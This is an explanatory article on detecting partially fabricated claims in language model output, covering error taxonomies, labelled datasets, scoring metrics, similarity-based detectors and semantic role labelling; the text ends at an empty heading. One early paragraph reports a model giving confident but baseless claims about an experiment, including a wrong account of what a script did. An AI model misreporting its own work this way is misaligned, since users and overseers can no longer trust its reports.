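# Detecting partially fabricated claims in language model output

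## What is a partially fabricated claim?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce statements that are untrue or unsupported by their source material. Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations. Many are small. For example, a model summarising a news article can get the people, place and year right but a number wrong, and the sentence will read as smoothly as if the number were correct. Such a sentence is a partially fabricated claim. A person or program can find the error only by comparing the sentence with its source text.

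A made-up example is enough to fix the terms. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Dr Osei's team enrolled 240 patients in Accra in 2021", and a model that has the article in front of it writes one of the following:

- Claim A: In 2021, Dr Osei's group recruited 240 patients in Accra.
- Claim B: Dr Osei's team enrolled 420 patients in Accra in 2021.
- Claim C: Dr Lindgren's team tested a new vaccine on schoolchildren in Oslo.

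The article is the source, which is the text we check a claim against. A retrieved web passage or a patient record can also be a source. A claim is a generated statement that can be true or false of the source. Claim A is faithful because it changes the wording but keeps the content. Claim B is a partial fabrication because the source supports some of its parts (who, what, where, when) and contradicts at least one (how many). A claim is also a partial fabrication if the source supports some of its parts but doesn't mention the faulty one. Claim C is a complete fabrication because its main content has no counterpart in the source.

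Whether output counts as partially fabricated depends on how much text is taken as the unit. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, describes a working session in which Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, produced accurate tables from result files alongside three claims that had no basis, including a wrong account of what a particular script did. The tone was the same throughout, and the author noticed the baseless claims only after challenging inconsistencies in the model's account of the experiment. The output as a whole mixed accurate and fabricated material, but most of its individual sentences were sound and a few were fundamentally wrong.

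### Faithful or factual, contradicted or unsupported

Model output is faithful if it agrees with a given source and factual if it agrees with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its classification on this distinction. One of its examples of unfaithfulness is a partial fabrication in the sense above. A passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary moves it to the mountain ranges of central Africa.

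A claim can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. If the article about Dr Osei has a misprint and the trial really enrolled 420 people, then claim B is factual but unfaithful to the article, and claim A is faithful but false. A detector that has only the article should still pass claim A and flag claim B.

An unfaithful claim can either contradict the source or merely lack support in it. (Older work on text generation calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination.) Claim B contradicts the source. The claim "Dr Osei's team enrolled 240 patients in Accra in 2021 with a government grant" lacks support, since the source doesn't mention money. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark, word by word, the errors in answers from six models. Their categories are "conflict" for contradicted content and "baseless information" for unsupported content, each with an evident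 and a subtle form. The two can be hard to tell apart. When a restaurant's data record had a blank field, some models wrote as though the blank meant "no". Niu and colleagues classed these errors as baseless information because a blank means the value is unknown, and they make up 11.5% of all the errors marked.

An unsupported detail, such as a government grant that the source doesn't mention, may happen to be true. Niu and colleagues still count such details as errors, arguing that models often get specifics wrong, partly because their stored knowledge is out of date. They add an extra tag to the details that may be true, and 1,928 of the 14,289 marked stretches of text (13.5%) carry it. By their counts, the share is about 29% in answers to everyday questions, roughly 10% in business descriptions and 8% in news summaries. It may be higher for everyday questions because they lead models to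 add general knowledge, much of which is correct.

Later work applies the same strict rule. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, instruct their judge models to assess faithfulness to the context even where the added information might be true. The judging instructions in *Duopra* (2026), a paper on spoken-dialogue agents, treat an answer given without any evidence as fabricated "even if coincidentally true". This is reasonable for checking against a source, because a reader who has only the source cannot tell whether an unsupported statement is true. However, the rule also rewards a detector for flagging some true statements, which matters to anyone who uses its scores to judge how well it detects false ones.

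### Conflicting uses of the word "fabrication"

Published taxonomies define fabrication differently, and under several of them claim B would not count as one. Huang and colleagues divide factual errors into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction is a claim that can be checked and turns out to be wrong, such as a model's statement that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. A fabrication is a claim that nobody can verify, or a large overstatement. Their example is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence.

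Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, keep this division in a scheme of eleven error types. A fabrication there either introduces an invented entity, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", a crystal network that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise, or attaches an unverifiable story to a real one. Liu and colleagues specify in their prompt that a wrong entity, date or number is not factual fabrication if its only fault is that it contradicts an established fact. They would classify a number that conflicts with a supplied document as "context inconsistency".

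Other papers define fabrication differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines factual fabrication as invented information that does not exist in reality, and includes exaggerations. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same phrase for made-up facts that are inconsistent with verifiable knowledge. A checker could refute such claims, so they are close to the opposite of unverifiable. The paper also notes that the field has not settled on one working definition of hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factual fabrication" for content that known evidence cannot verify, and lists "context fabrication" separately as a faithfulness error. *Duopra* uses the term most broadly, counting any asserted factual result as fabricated if it is absent from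 the evidence or contradicts it.

From here on, "fabrication" has this wide sense and means any content that a given source contradicts or does not support. The narrow sense is useful for studying how models come to invent things, but it would exclude a claim with one changed number, which is the clearest case of a claim that is mostly right. When other work reports a high score for detecting "fabrication" in the narrow sense, that score is not evidence that the detector would catch 420 in place of 240.

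### The usual kinds

Most partial fabrications change one element of an otherwise supported sentence. The direction example below needs a slightly fuller source, in which enrolment rose to 240.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | Dr Mensah's team enrolled 240 patients in Accra in 2021. |
| Number | Dr Osei's team enrolled 420 patients in Accra in 2021. |
| Negation | Dr Osei's team did not enrol 240 patients in Accra in 2021. |
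| Direction | Enrolment fell to 240 patients in 2021. |
| Relation | Dr Osei's team discharged 240 patients in Accra in 2021. |
| Added clause | Dr Osei's team enrolled 240 patients in Accra in 2021, half of whom later withdrew. |

Real cases are often messier. In one answer that Niu and colleagues reproduce, a model advises booking a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the source, but they give the period when such scans are best performed. The best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A program that only checked whether each number occurs in the source would miss the error. In other examples from Niu and colleagues, models write that a restaurant "takes reservations" although its record lists reservations as false (negation), that injured people were "airlifted" to Kathmandu although most went by road (relation), and that a happy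 hour runs "from 4 pm to 7 pm" although the source contains only a customer's praise for it (added detail).

One sentence can also contain two errors. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) discuss a summary of two American employment laws. In the summary, one law applies to employers with "twenty or more" employees, where the source has "four to fifteen". They identify "twenty" as the error, but the same sentence also wrongly attaches "four to fifteen" to the other law.

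A claim that leaves out part of its source is normally just incomplete. The judges in *Duopra*, for example, must not mark "August" as fabricated when the source has a full date in August. Xu and colleagues list omission among their hallucination types for tasks that call for a complete rendering, but a claim whose remaining words are all supported is not a fabrication in the sense used here. It becomes one when the missing word qualified or negated the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small study of questions that reference material answers only in part, gives the example of "most programmes require 6.5", which a model turned into "the score needed is 6.5". Dropping "most" makes the claim stronger than the source supports, and dropping "not" would reverse the source's meaning.

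### Three datasets

Detection experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled errors. The collections differ in where the errors came from and how finely people marked them.

*HaluEval* contains 30,000 errors that ChatGPT wrote on request. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave it a correct answer, dialogue reply or news summary, asked for a plausible but wrong version of similar length, and then had it choose the more convincing of two attempts. The instructions included a worked example that replaced "U.S. Highway 60" with "U.S. Highway 70". In one of the resulting answers, ChatGPT gave a politician's party as "Labour Party" instead of "Conservative". An answer that short is a mostly true claim only when read together with its question. A further 5,000 items are ordinary ChatGPT replies, and human labellers found errors in 977 of them. The question-answering part is still in use,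 for instance in *CHORD* (2026), a study of detection across several models. Errors written on request may not resemble the ones models make by themselves, an objection that Niu and colleagues raise against synthetic data in general.

RAGTruth, a dataset by Niu and colleagues, contains 17,790 responses from language models that were not instructed to make errors. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarised news. Two people independently marked each span of words containing an error, and 43.1% of the responses had at least one. The annotators agreed on whether a response had an error in 91.8% of cases, but on where it was in only 78.8%. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates describe superseded systems, though the marked errors can still be used to test a detector. Many studies discard the span-level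 detail. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels a whole response as hallucinated if it contains a single marked span, so a response with one wrong number gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

WikiBio GPT-3 consists of 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly biographies, that GPT-3 wrote from a name alone. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, labelled the 1,908 sentences as accurate (27.0%), "minor inaccurate" (33.1%) or "major inaccurate" (39.9%). A minor inaccurate sentence is on topic but contains some wrong information, and a major inaccurate sentence is entirely hallucinated. The two inaccurate labels roughly correspond to partial and complete fabrication, but they measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because GPT-3 had no source text. Annotators seem to agree less on how wrong a sentence is than on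 whether it is wrong. On the 201 sentences that two people labelled, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.748 for accurate against inaccurate and 0.595 for all three labels.

### How to read the scores

Suppose a detector examines 200 claims, of which 50 are fabricated, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
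| Faithful | 15 | 135 | 150 |

Recall is the share of fabricated claims that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fabricated, here 40 of 55, or 73%. The false positive rate is the share of faithful claims wrongly flagged, here 15 of 150, or 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Here it is 0.76. Treating "faithful" as the class to find gives an F1 of 0.92, and the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.84, is the macro F1.

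Precision depends on how common fabrications are. If the same detector checks 1,000 claims, 50 of them fabricated, it will correctly flag 40 of the fabricated claims and wrongly flag 95 faithful ones. Precision falls from 73% to 30%, even though recall and the false positive rate are unchanged. Precision measured on a dataset where half the items are errors is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision on a system whose output is mostly right.

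A single score can hide large differences in the kinds of errors judges make. Liu and colleagues tested judges on 2,675 RAGTruth responses and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of clean responses passed. A cheap classifier from Perplexity and OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-6-sol both scored about 82.7%. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.2% of clean responses and missed 31.5% of hallucinated ones, while gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%.

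All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a claim, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fabricated claim higher than a random faithful one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector scores a faithful claim A at 0.2 and two fabricated claims, B and C, at 0.3 and 0.9. Its AUC on these three is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it misses claim B. Some papers report a different measure, AUC-PR, which is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. On AUC-PR, guessing scores the share of positives in the data, which is 0.73 for inaccurate sentences in WikiBio GPT-3.

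## Can semantic similarity detect a claim that is mostly true?

A similarity detector measures how close a claim is to its source and flags the claim if the two are too far apart. It can catch claim C, which has a different doctor, city and subject from the article about Dr Osei. Claim B is harder to catch because it changes 240 to 420 and copies everything else, so by most measures it is closer to the source than an accurate paraphrase.

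### Three similarity scores

ROUGE-L, which Lin published in 2004 and researchers often use to grade summaries, compares only the words. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then:

- recall = LCS length / number of words in the source
- precision = LCS length / number of words in the claim
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two

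Recall and precision here measure the overlap between two texts, not how well a detector finds errors. The source sentence about Dr Osei has ten words. Claim B keeps nine of them in order, so it scores 0.9. Claim A is faithful, but it moves the year to the front and replaces "team enrolled" with "group recruited". Its longest common subsequence with the source is six words, "Dr Osei's 240 patients in Accra", so it scores 0.6.

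BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through BERT, a language model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers that depends on its context. They then match each token to the most similar token in the other text. The measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

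- recall = the average, over source tokens, of the highest cosine with any claim token
- precision = the average, over claim tokens, of the highest cosine with any source token
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two, as before

As an invented example, suppose that 420 and 240, "group" and "team", and "recruited" and "enrolled" each match with a cosine of 0.8, and that all other words match perfectly. Claim B, which is fabricated, then has a precision of (9 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.98, still higher than claim A's (8 + 1.6) / 10 = 0.96.

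An optional weighting can reverse this. Zhang and colleagues weight each token by −log(share of reference sentences that contain the token), so rare tokens count for more. If 240 and 420 each counted three times as much as any other word, claim B would fall to 0.95 and claim A would rise to 0.97. But the weighting only helps when the wrong word is rare. It doesn't help when a claim drops "not" from its source, because the claim then has no unmatched word to weight.

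Zhang and colleagues also rescale the scores, because raw values fall in a narrow range. They subtract a baseline b, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and divide by 1 − b. The rescaled scores are easier to read, but their ranking is unchanged, so rescaling cannot improve detection. They designed BERTScore to compare a translation or image caption with a human-written reference. On translations it tracked human ratings well, but deciding which of two translations is better overall is a different task from finding one false word.

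The most common method today gives each text a single embedding. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych average BERT's token vectors into one sentence vector and train the model so that the cosine between sentence vectors reflects similarity in meaning. One version of the training uses triplets of a sentence, a similar sentence and a dissimilar one, and trains the model to place the first sentence closer to the similar one than to the dissimilar one. A detector then computes one cosine between the claim and the source and compares it with a threshold.

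### A toy model

A simplified embedding shows why claim B gets through. Give every word its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and let the sentence vector be the sum of its word vectors. Take a source of n different words and a claim that replaces one of them. The two sentence vectors share n − 1 terms, so their dot product is n − 1. Each has length √n. The cosine is therefore

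(n − 1) / (√n × √n) = (n − 1) / n.

For claim B, n is 10 and the cosine is 0.9, if the two uses of "in" in the source (one for the place, one for the year) count as different words. By the same argument, a ten-word claim that shares k words with the source scores k/10. The faithful sentence "Dr Osei's group recruited 240 people within Accra during 2021" shares only five words with the source, so it scores 0.5.

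| Claim | Faithful? | ROUGE-L | Toy cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim B (420 for 240) | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claim A (light paraphrase) | Yes | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Looser paraphrase | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claim C (different study) | No | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A threshold of 0.4 catches claim C and passes both faithful paraphrases, but no threshold catches claim B without also flagging both paraphrases. The AUC on these four claims is 0.5, the same as guessing, because the detector ranks claim C correctly against both paraphrases and ranks claim B incorrectly against both. An average score can hide the fact that a detector performs perfectly on one kind of fabrication and fails completely on another.

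Length makes the problem worse. One wrong word in a 100-word answer leaves a toy cosine of 0.99.

### Where real encoders differ

In a real encoder, related words have similar vectors. "Recruited" is close to "enrolled", so an accurate paraphrase scores well above its value in the toy model. But 420 is also close to 240, because the two numbers occur in similar contexts, so claim B's score rises too. Real encoders also take word order and context into account. They can therefore separate "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", which have identical vectors in the toy model, though how far apart they place them depends on their training.

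Training seems to do little to help embedding models tell numbers apart. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the answers might give a ratio of 220 or 180. A model succeeded if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Accuracy averaged 54% across 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. For three-digit whole numbers such as 240 and 420, the average was 50.6%, and the best model reached 53.9%. The models did best on numbers such as 0.8, at about 62%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older encoders.

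This test is harder than comparing claim B with its source, because the model must capture that 220 is above 200, not just that the two numbers differ. An exact copy of the source has a cosine of 1, and changing 240 to 420 usually lowers it. But harmless rewording also lowers it, often by more.

### "The Semantic Illusion"

How many faithful answers must a similarity detector flag in order to catch nearly all the fabricated ones? Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured this in December 2025 on four datasets. The detector averages three scores, each of which rises as an answer looks less supported:

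- Document distance is 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer's embedding and that of any source document.
- Weakest entailment uses an NLI model to estimate, for each sentence of the answer, the probability that a document entails it. The score is 1 minus the probability for the least supported sentence.
- Unmatched words is the share of the answer's content words whose similarity to every word in the documents is below 0.3.

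Claim B would probably score zero on unmatched words, since 420 needs only a weak resemblance to 240 to count as matched.

Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, which chooses a cut-off with a known error rate. The method sorts the scores of n answers known to be fabricated from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1) × 0.05, rounded up. With 600 answers, this is the 31st lowest score. A new fabricated answer of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ordering, so it scores below the threshold, and the detector misses it, about 5% of the time. The exact figure is 31/601, or 5.2%, and rounding down would have kept it under 5%. This controls recall, which Sinha calls coverage, but not false positives, so a detector that flags everything also meets the guarantee.

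| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, unprompted | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | GPT-3, unprompted | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers resemble complete fabrications like claim C. Their scores averaged 0.49, against 0.11 for correct answers, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for answers with errors and 0.30 for faithful ones. To catch 95% of the errors there, Sinha had to lower the threshold from 0.47 to 0.06, which flagged every faithful answer too. At 80% recall, the false positive rate was still 90%. Each of the three scores used alone had a false positive rate of 98% or more.

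Sinha then tried other detectors on HaluEval, including a cross-encoder, which reads both texts together instead of embedding them separately, and an attention method, which measures how much a model attends to the source while processing the answer.

| Detector on HaluEval | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small open embedding model | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
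| Cross-encoder | 94.9% | 99% |
| Attention method | 98.6% | 100% |
| Ensemble of two NLI models | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

Sinha concludes that similarity measures cannot detect errors that keep the source's topic and style, but that language models can detect them by reasoning.

### How far the argument holds

The judge's low false positive rate came only partly from flagging less. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, missed a third of the errors, but when Sinha lowered the similarity detector's recall to 67% as well, the detector's false positive rate was still about 78%. There is less support for the idea that the judge did better by reasoning, because Sinha's prompt asked for a one-word verdict and the experiment doesn't show how the judge reached it.

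The ensemble of two NLI models caught nearly as many errors as the embedding models that flagged every faithful answer, while wrongly flagging 57% of faithful answers (95% interval 46% to 68%). That rate is still too high for practical use, but it is a clear improvement even allowing for sampling error, so grouping NLI with the failures is also too harsh.

HaluEval's errors are synthetic, like the swapped answers, although Sinha describes them as real. ChatGPT wrote them on request for what Li and colleagues intended as a difficult test. The two datasets differ in how closely their errors resemble correct answers. The evidence about unprompted errors comes mainly from RAGTruth, where the result supports the same conclusion but the sample is small. Sinha used 300 responses, with only 65 faithful ones in the test, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate is 77% to 95%.

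On HaluEval, Sinha's detector is worse than random at two settings. Flagging answers at random gives a false positive rate equal to recall, but the detector's false positive rate is 100% at 94.5% recall and 90% at 80.6% recall. The answers it scores as most faithful are therefore disproportionately fabricated.

Answer length may be part of the reason. In HaluEval's question-answering set, many correct answers are a word or two long, and the instructions allowed fabricated answers to be about five words longer. In the toy model, a correct one-word answer taken from a 50-word passage has a cosine of 1 / √50 = 0.14 with that passage, while a ten-word sentence with one wrong word has a cosine of 9 / √(10 × 50) = 0.40. The longer answer looks better supported because it repeats more of the passage.

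*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in HaluEval and other datasets, and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. In the 15,443 pairs of financial question-answering responses in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Sinha's 100% may therefore partly measure a difference in format, and a test on answers of matched length would show how much.

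Hallucinations score higher than faithful text on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), so Sinha is wrong to call the direction on WikiBio "opposite to HaluEval". The gap is larger on WikiBio, as one would expect from GPT-3's cruder errors. The 50% false positive rate on WikiBio is also imprecise, because 92% of the 238 texts contain hallucinations and at most about 19 are faithful. The detector's 91.6% accuracy is roughly what it would get by flagging every text.

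Sinha theorizes from the supposed reversal that older models invent entire claims while newer ones produce plausible near-misses, so similarity detectors will get worse as models improve. This may be true, but comparing WikiBio with HaluEval cannot establish it, because HaluEval's errors are near-misses by design. Sinha read 30 examples from each dataset and found subtle rewordings or faulty inferences in 87% of the HaluEval errors, which is what ChatGPT had been told to write. On RAGTruth, where models were not told to make errors, the false positive rates for OpenAI, Llama 2 and Mistral models were nearly the same (86% to 89%).

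### Adding a false detail can raise the score

Claim B swaps one detail for another. A claim can also add a false detail to a correct statement. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on such additions, using images as the sources and captions as the claims. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and captions in a shared space, so the cosine between their embeddings measures how well a caption fits an image. The experiment tested whether adding a false detail to a caption lowers that cosine, as it should.

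They built each test item in four steps:

1. A language model splits an image's caption into entities ("brown horse") and relations ("horse near barn").
2. It makes a small change to each part to produce a plausible false version, such as "horse inside barn".
3. One correct entity becomes the short description, for instance "a log".
4. Adding one false part to it makes the half-truth, for instance "a log and zebras".

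The embedding model is right if the short description has a higher cosine similarity with the image than the half-truth does. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Other AI models screened the false parts, and the authors then checked the final candidates against the images by hand, discarding any that were true or ambiguous. This left 1,437 comparisons from two image collections. The table gives accuracy on the 509 that use photographs from COCO, a standard set of captioned images, and false parts written by the language model Qwen.

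| Model | All | False entity added | False relation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0% | 40.2% | 27.8% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 73.6% | 79.2% |

CLIP scored the half-truth higher about two-thirds of the time, and did worst when the objects were right but the relation between them was wrong. NegCLIP, a variant trained partly on deliberately wrong captions, still performed below chance on relations.

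Kargi and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training, which matches images to whole captions and does little to make the model check each part. Their remedy, CS-CLIP, also trains the model to score a correct part of a caption above a slightly altered, false version of it. The false versions account for most of the gain, since training on separate parts without them gave only 47.7%. However, average accuracy at classifying images into categories the model was not specifically trained on fell from 63.6% to 59.9%. The remedy also works best on errors like those in its training. When a different language model (Mistral) wrote the training errors, accuracy on false relations fell from 79.2% to 60.4%.

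The half-truth is always the longer text, so a model that scores shorter captions higher would pass the test on length alone. Kargi and colleagues checked for this by adding a correct longer description to the comparison. CS-CLIP ranked the correct longer description first, the short one second and the half-truth last in 58.2% of cases, compared with 17% expected from random ordering.

The experiment does not involve text sources, but the toy model behaves similarly. Suppose a source has 20 different words and a faithful claim uses ten of them. The cosine is 10 / √(10 × 20) = 0.71. If the claim gains a false clause of five new words, three of which occur in the source, the cosine rises to 13 / √(15 × 20) = 0.75. A false addition that reuses the source's vocabulary can therefore make a claim look better supported. CS-CLIP's results suggest that training on small errors could make text embeddings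 more sensitive to them too, though perhaps only to the kinds of error in the training data.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

Some similarity detectors do worse than guessing overall. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested simple similarity scores on 5,000 answers by Llama 2 to reading-comprehension questions. Embedding cosine had an AUC of 0.411, and a word-overlap score had 0.422. Given one fabricated and one faithful answer, the cosine detector rated the fabricated one more suspicious only 41% of the time. Reversing its output would give an AUC of 0.589.

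This pattern resembles the failure on claim B but is weak evidence for it. The scores appear to compare each answer with a reference answer, not with the source passage. The dataset also includes questions that the passage does not answer, and a model that correctly declines to answer them may look suspicious because there is no reference answer for its refusal to resemble. The labels came from a small language model, Mistral-7B. A sign error in the scoring would also produce this pattern.

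RAGTruth provides a better-matched case. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jianru Shen linked each sentence of an answer to every retrieved passage whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.4, then computed measures such as the share of sentences with at least one link. The best single measure had an AUC of 0.589 across all six models. A classifier combining five measures had an AUC of 0.556 overall, but only 0.456 on GPT-4's answers and 0.244 on GPT-3.5's.

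Shen suggests that these two models keep close to the wording of the passages even when they add something unsupported. GPT-4's answer about how to clean under laptop keys without removing them included one unsupported step but got the highest possible consistency score. A Llama 2 answer that brought up a SIM card, which none of the passages mentioned, got the lowest. The explanation fits these examples, but the low AUC values depend on very few errors. If the test set has the same error rates as the full data, it contains about 11 fabricated answers from GPT-3.5 and six from GPT-4. A benchmark of detectors that need only an ordinary processor supports Shen's explanation, since its plausible errors overlapped more with the source than its faithful answers did. On MedFabric, another benchmark, embedding detectors performed close to chance.

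### What similarity is still good for

Similarity works better when the text being checked should match a reference sentence as a whole. *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024) compared machine translations, definitions and paraphrases with reference texts, and flagged any output whose cosine similarity to its reference was 0.5 or less. This method was right 70.6% of the time on one set and 65.8% on another. That made it usable, but an NLI model did better on the same data, at 77.7% and 78.0%.

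Semantic similarity can also filter out off-topic answers with little compute. It easily catches Sinha's swapped answers, Llama 2's SIM card and claim C. The threshold should be low enough to pass loose paraphrases, so errors like claim B will pass too. The filter will also miss some complete fabrications. For example, "Dr Osei's team treated malaria patients in Accra in 2019" is about a different study, but it shares the doctor, the city and much of the wording.

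Embedding similarity is most useful before the check itself, because it can quickly find the one or two sentences that bear on a given claim in an article that may have 50. Its insensitivity to details is an advantage here. To refute claim B, a checker needs the sentence that contains 240, and a search that treated 420 and 240 as unrelated might miss it. If the article contains several near-identical sentences, such as enrolment figures for Accra in 2021 and Kumasi in 2022, the search may return the wrong one. It is safer to retrieve several of the closest sentences and pass them all to a method that compares the details.

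## What does comparing who did what to whom add?

A similarity score covers a whole sentence, so it can stay high when one word is wrong. Semantic role labelling (SRL) splits the sentence into parts: who did something, what they did, to whom or what, when and where. A checker can then compare each part of a claim with the matching part of its source, such as the people involved or the number enrolled.

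### Roles and word order

An SRL program finds the verbs in a sentence and marks the words that fill each verb's roles. In the source sentence about Dr Osei, the verb is "enrolled". Its agent, the one who acts, is "Dr Osei's team". Its patient, the linguistic term for the one the action affects, is "240 patients". "In 2021" is the time and "in Accra" is the location.

Who did what to whom stays the same when a sentence changes from active to passive. In "240 patients were enrolled by Dr Osei's team", the patients are the grammatical subject, but the team is still the agent. A checker that compares subjects, verbs and objects, like one that Goodrich and colleagues proposed in 2019, can mistake this rewording for a change of meaning.

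Comparing roles also reveals a swap that comparing words misses. Suppose a source reads "The regulator sued the company". The table shows ROUGE-L, the word-order measure from the previous section, and the share of roles that match exactly for a false claim and a true one.

| Claim | True? | ROUGE-L | Roles matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sued the regulator | No | 0.60 | 1 of 3 |
| The company was sued by the regulator | Yes | 0.50 | 3 of 3 |

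ROUGE-L ranks the false claim above the passive sentence. The toy embedding ignores word order, so it gives the false claim a cosine similarity of 1. When roles are compared, the false claim has the wrong agent and the wrong patient, while the passive sentence matches throughout (ignoring the word "by").

### SRLScore

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) turns this idea into a metric for news summaries, called SRLScore. An SRL program converts each verb in the source and in the summary into a tuple, a list with seven slots: agent, negation, relation (the verb itself), patient, recipient, time and location. Slots with nothing to fill them stay empty. The source sentence about Dr Osei becomes

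(Dr Osei's team, –, enrolled, 240 patients, –, in 2021, in Accra).

Let c be a tuple from the claim and r a tuple from the source. The support that r gives to c is

S(c | r) = Σ wᵢ × sim(cᵢ, rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run over the slots that the claim fills, wᵢ is the weight of slot i, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. By default every slot has the weight 1/7, so S is the average similarity over the filled slots. The metric compares each claim tuple with every source tuple, keeps the best match and averages the results:

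SRLScore = (1 / number of claim tuples) × Σ over c of [max over r of S(c | r)].

Dividing by the weights of the filled slots avoids penalizing a summary for leaving things out. Without this step, even an exact copy of the source sentence would score only 5/7, because that sentence has no negation or recipient.

Claim B fills five slots, one of them incorrectly. If sim requires an exact match, the claim scores 4/5 = 0.8. Another option for sim is ROUGE-1 precision, the share of words in the claim's slot that also occur in the source's slot. "420 patients" shares one of its two words with "240 patients", so that slot scores 0.5 and the claim scores 4.5/5 = 0.9.

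| Claim | Faithful? | Exact match | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A (light paraphrase) | Yes | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Claim B (420 for 240) | No | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claim C (different study) | No | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The average therefore hides the error much as a similarity score does, and claim B still scores higher than the faithful claim A, which loses points for "group" and "recruited". A third option, word vectors, gives "recruited" partial credit for resembling "enrolled", but it also gives 420 credit for resembling 240. The individual slot scores are more useful than the average because, for claim B, they flag only the patient slot, so a reader knows which words to check.

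The scoring rule gives different results for other kinds of partial fabrication. The added clause "half of whom later withdrew" has its own verb, so it forms a second tuple with no match in the source. If the SRL program separates the two tuples cleanly, the claim's score falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. An addition without a verb can leave the score unchanged. "With a government grant" fits none of the seven slots, so the claim scores a perfect 1 unless the program attaches the phrase to the patients.

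The formula also misses a dropped "not". If the source says that the team did not enrol 240 patients and the claim says that it did, the claim's negation slot is empty, so the formula skips it. Skipping an empty slot is right when the claim only omits a date, but omitting a negation reverses the meaning. Requiring the negation slots to agree even when one is empty would fix this.

Matching whole tuples helps when a source contains several similar facts. Suppose the article also reports that Dr Osei's team enrolled 420 patients in Kumasi in 2022. Claim B matches the Accra tuple on four slots and the Kumasi tuple on three, so its score stays at 0.8. An earlier metric by Fischer and colleagues (2022) instead pooled each role across the whole document into "role buckets". In a simple version of that design, "420 patients" would match an entry in the patient bucket and "in Accra" would match one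 in the location bucket, so the claim would look fully supported. This may be one reason Fischer and colleagues found that their metric agreed with human ratings less well than its rivals did.

### Agreement with human ratings

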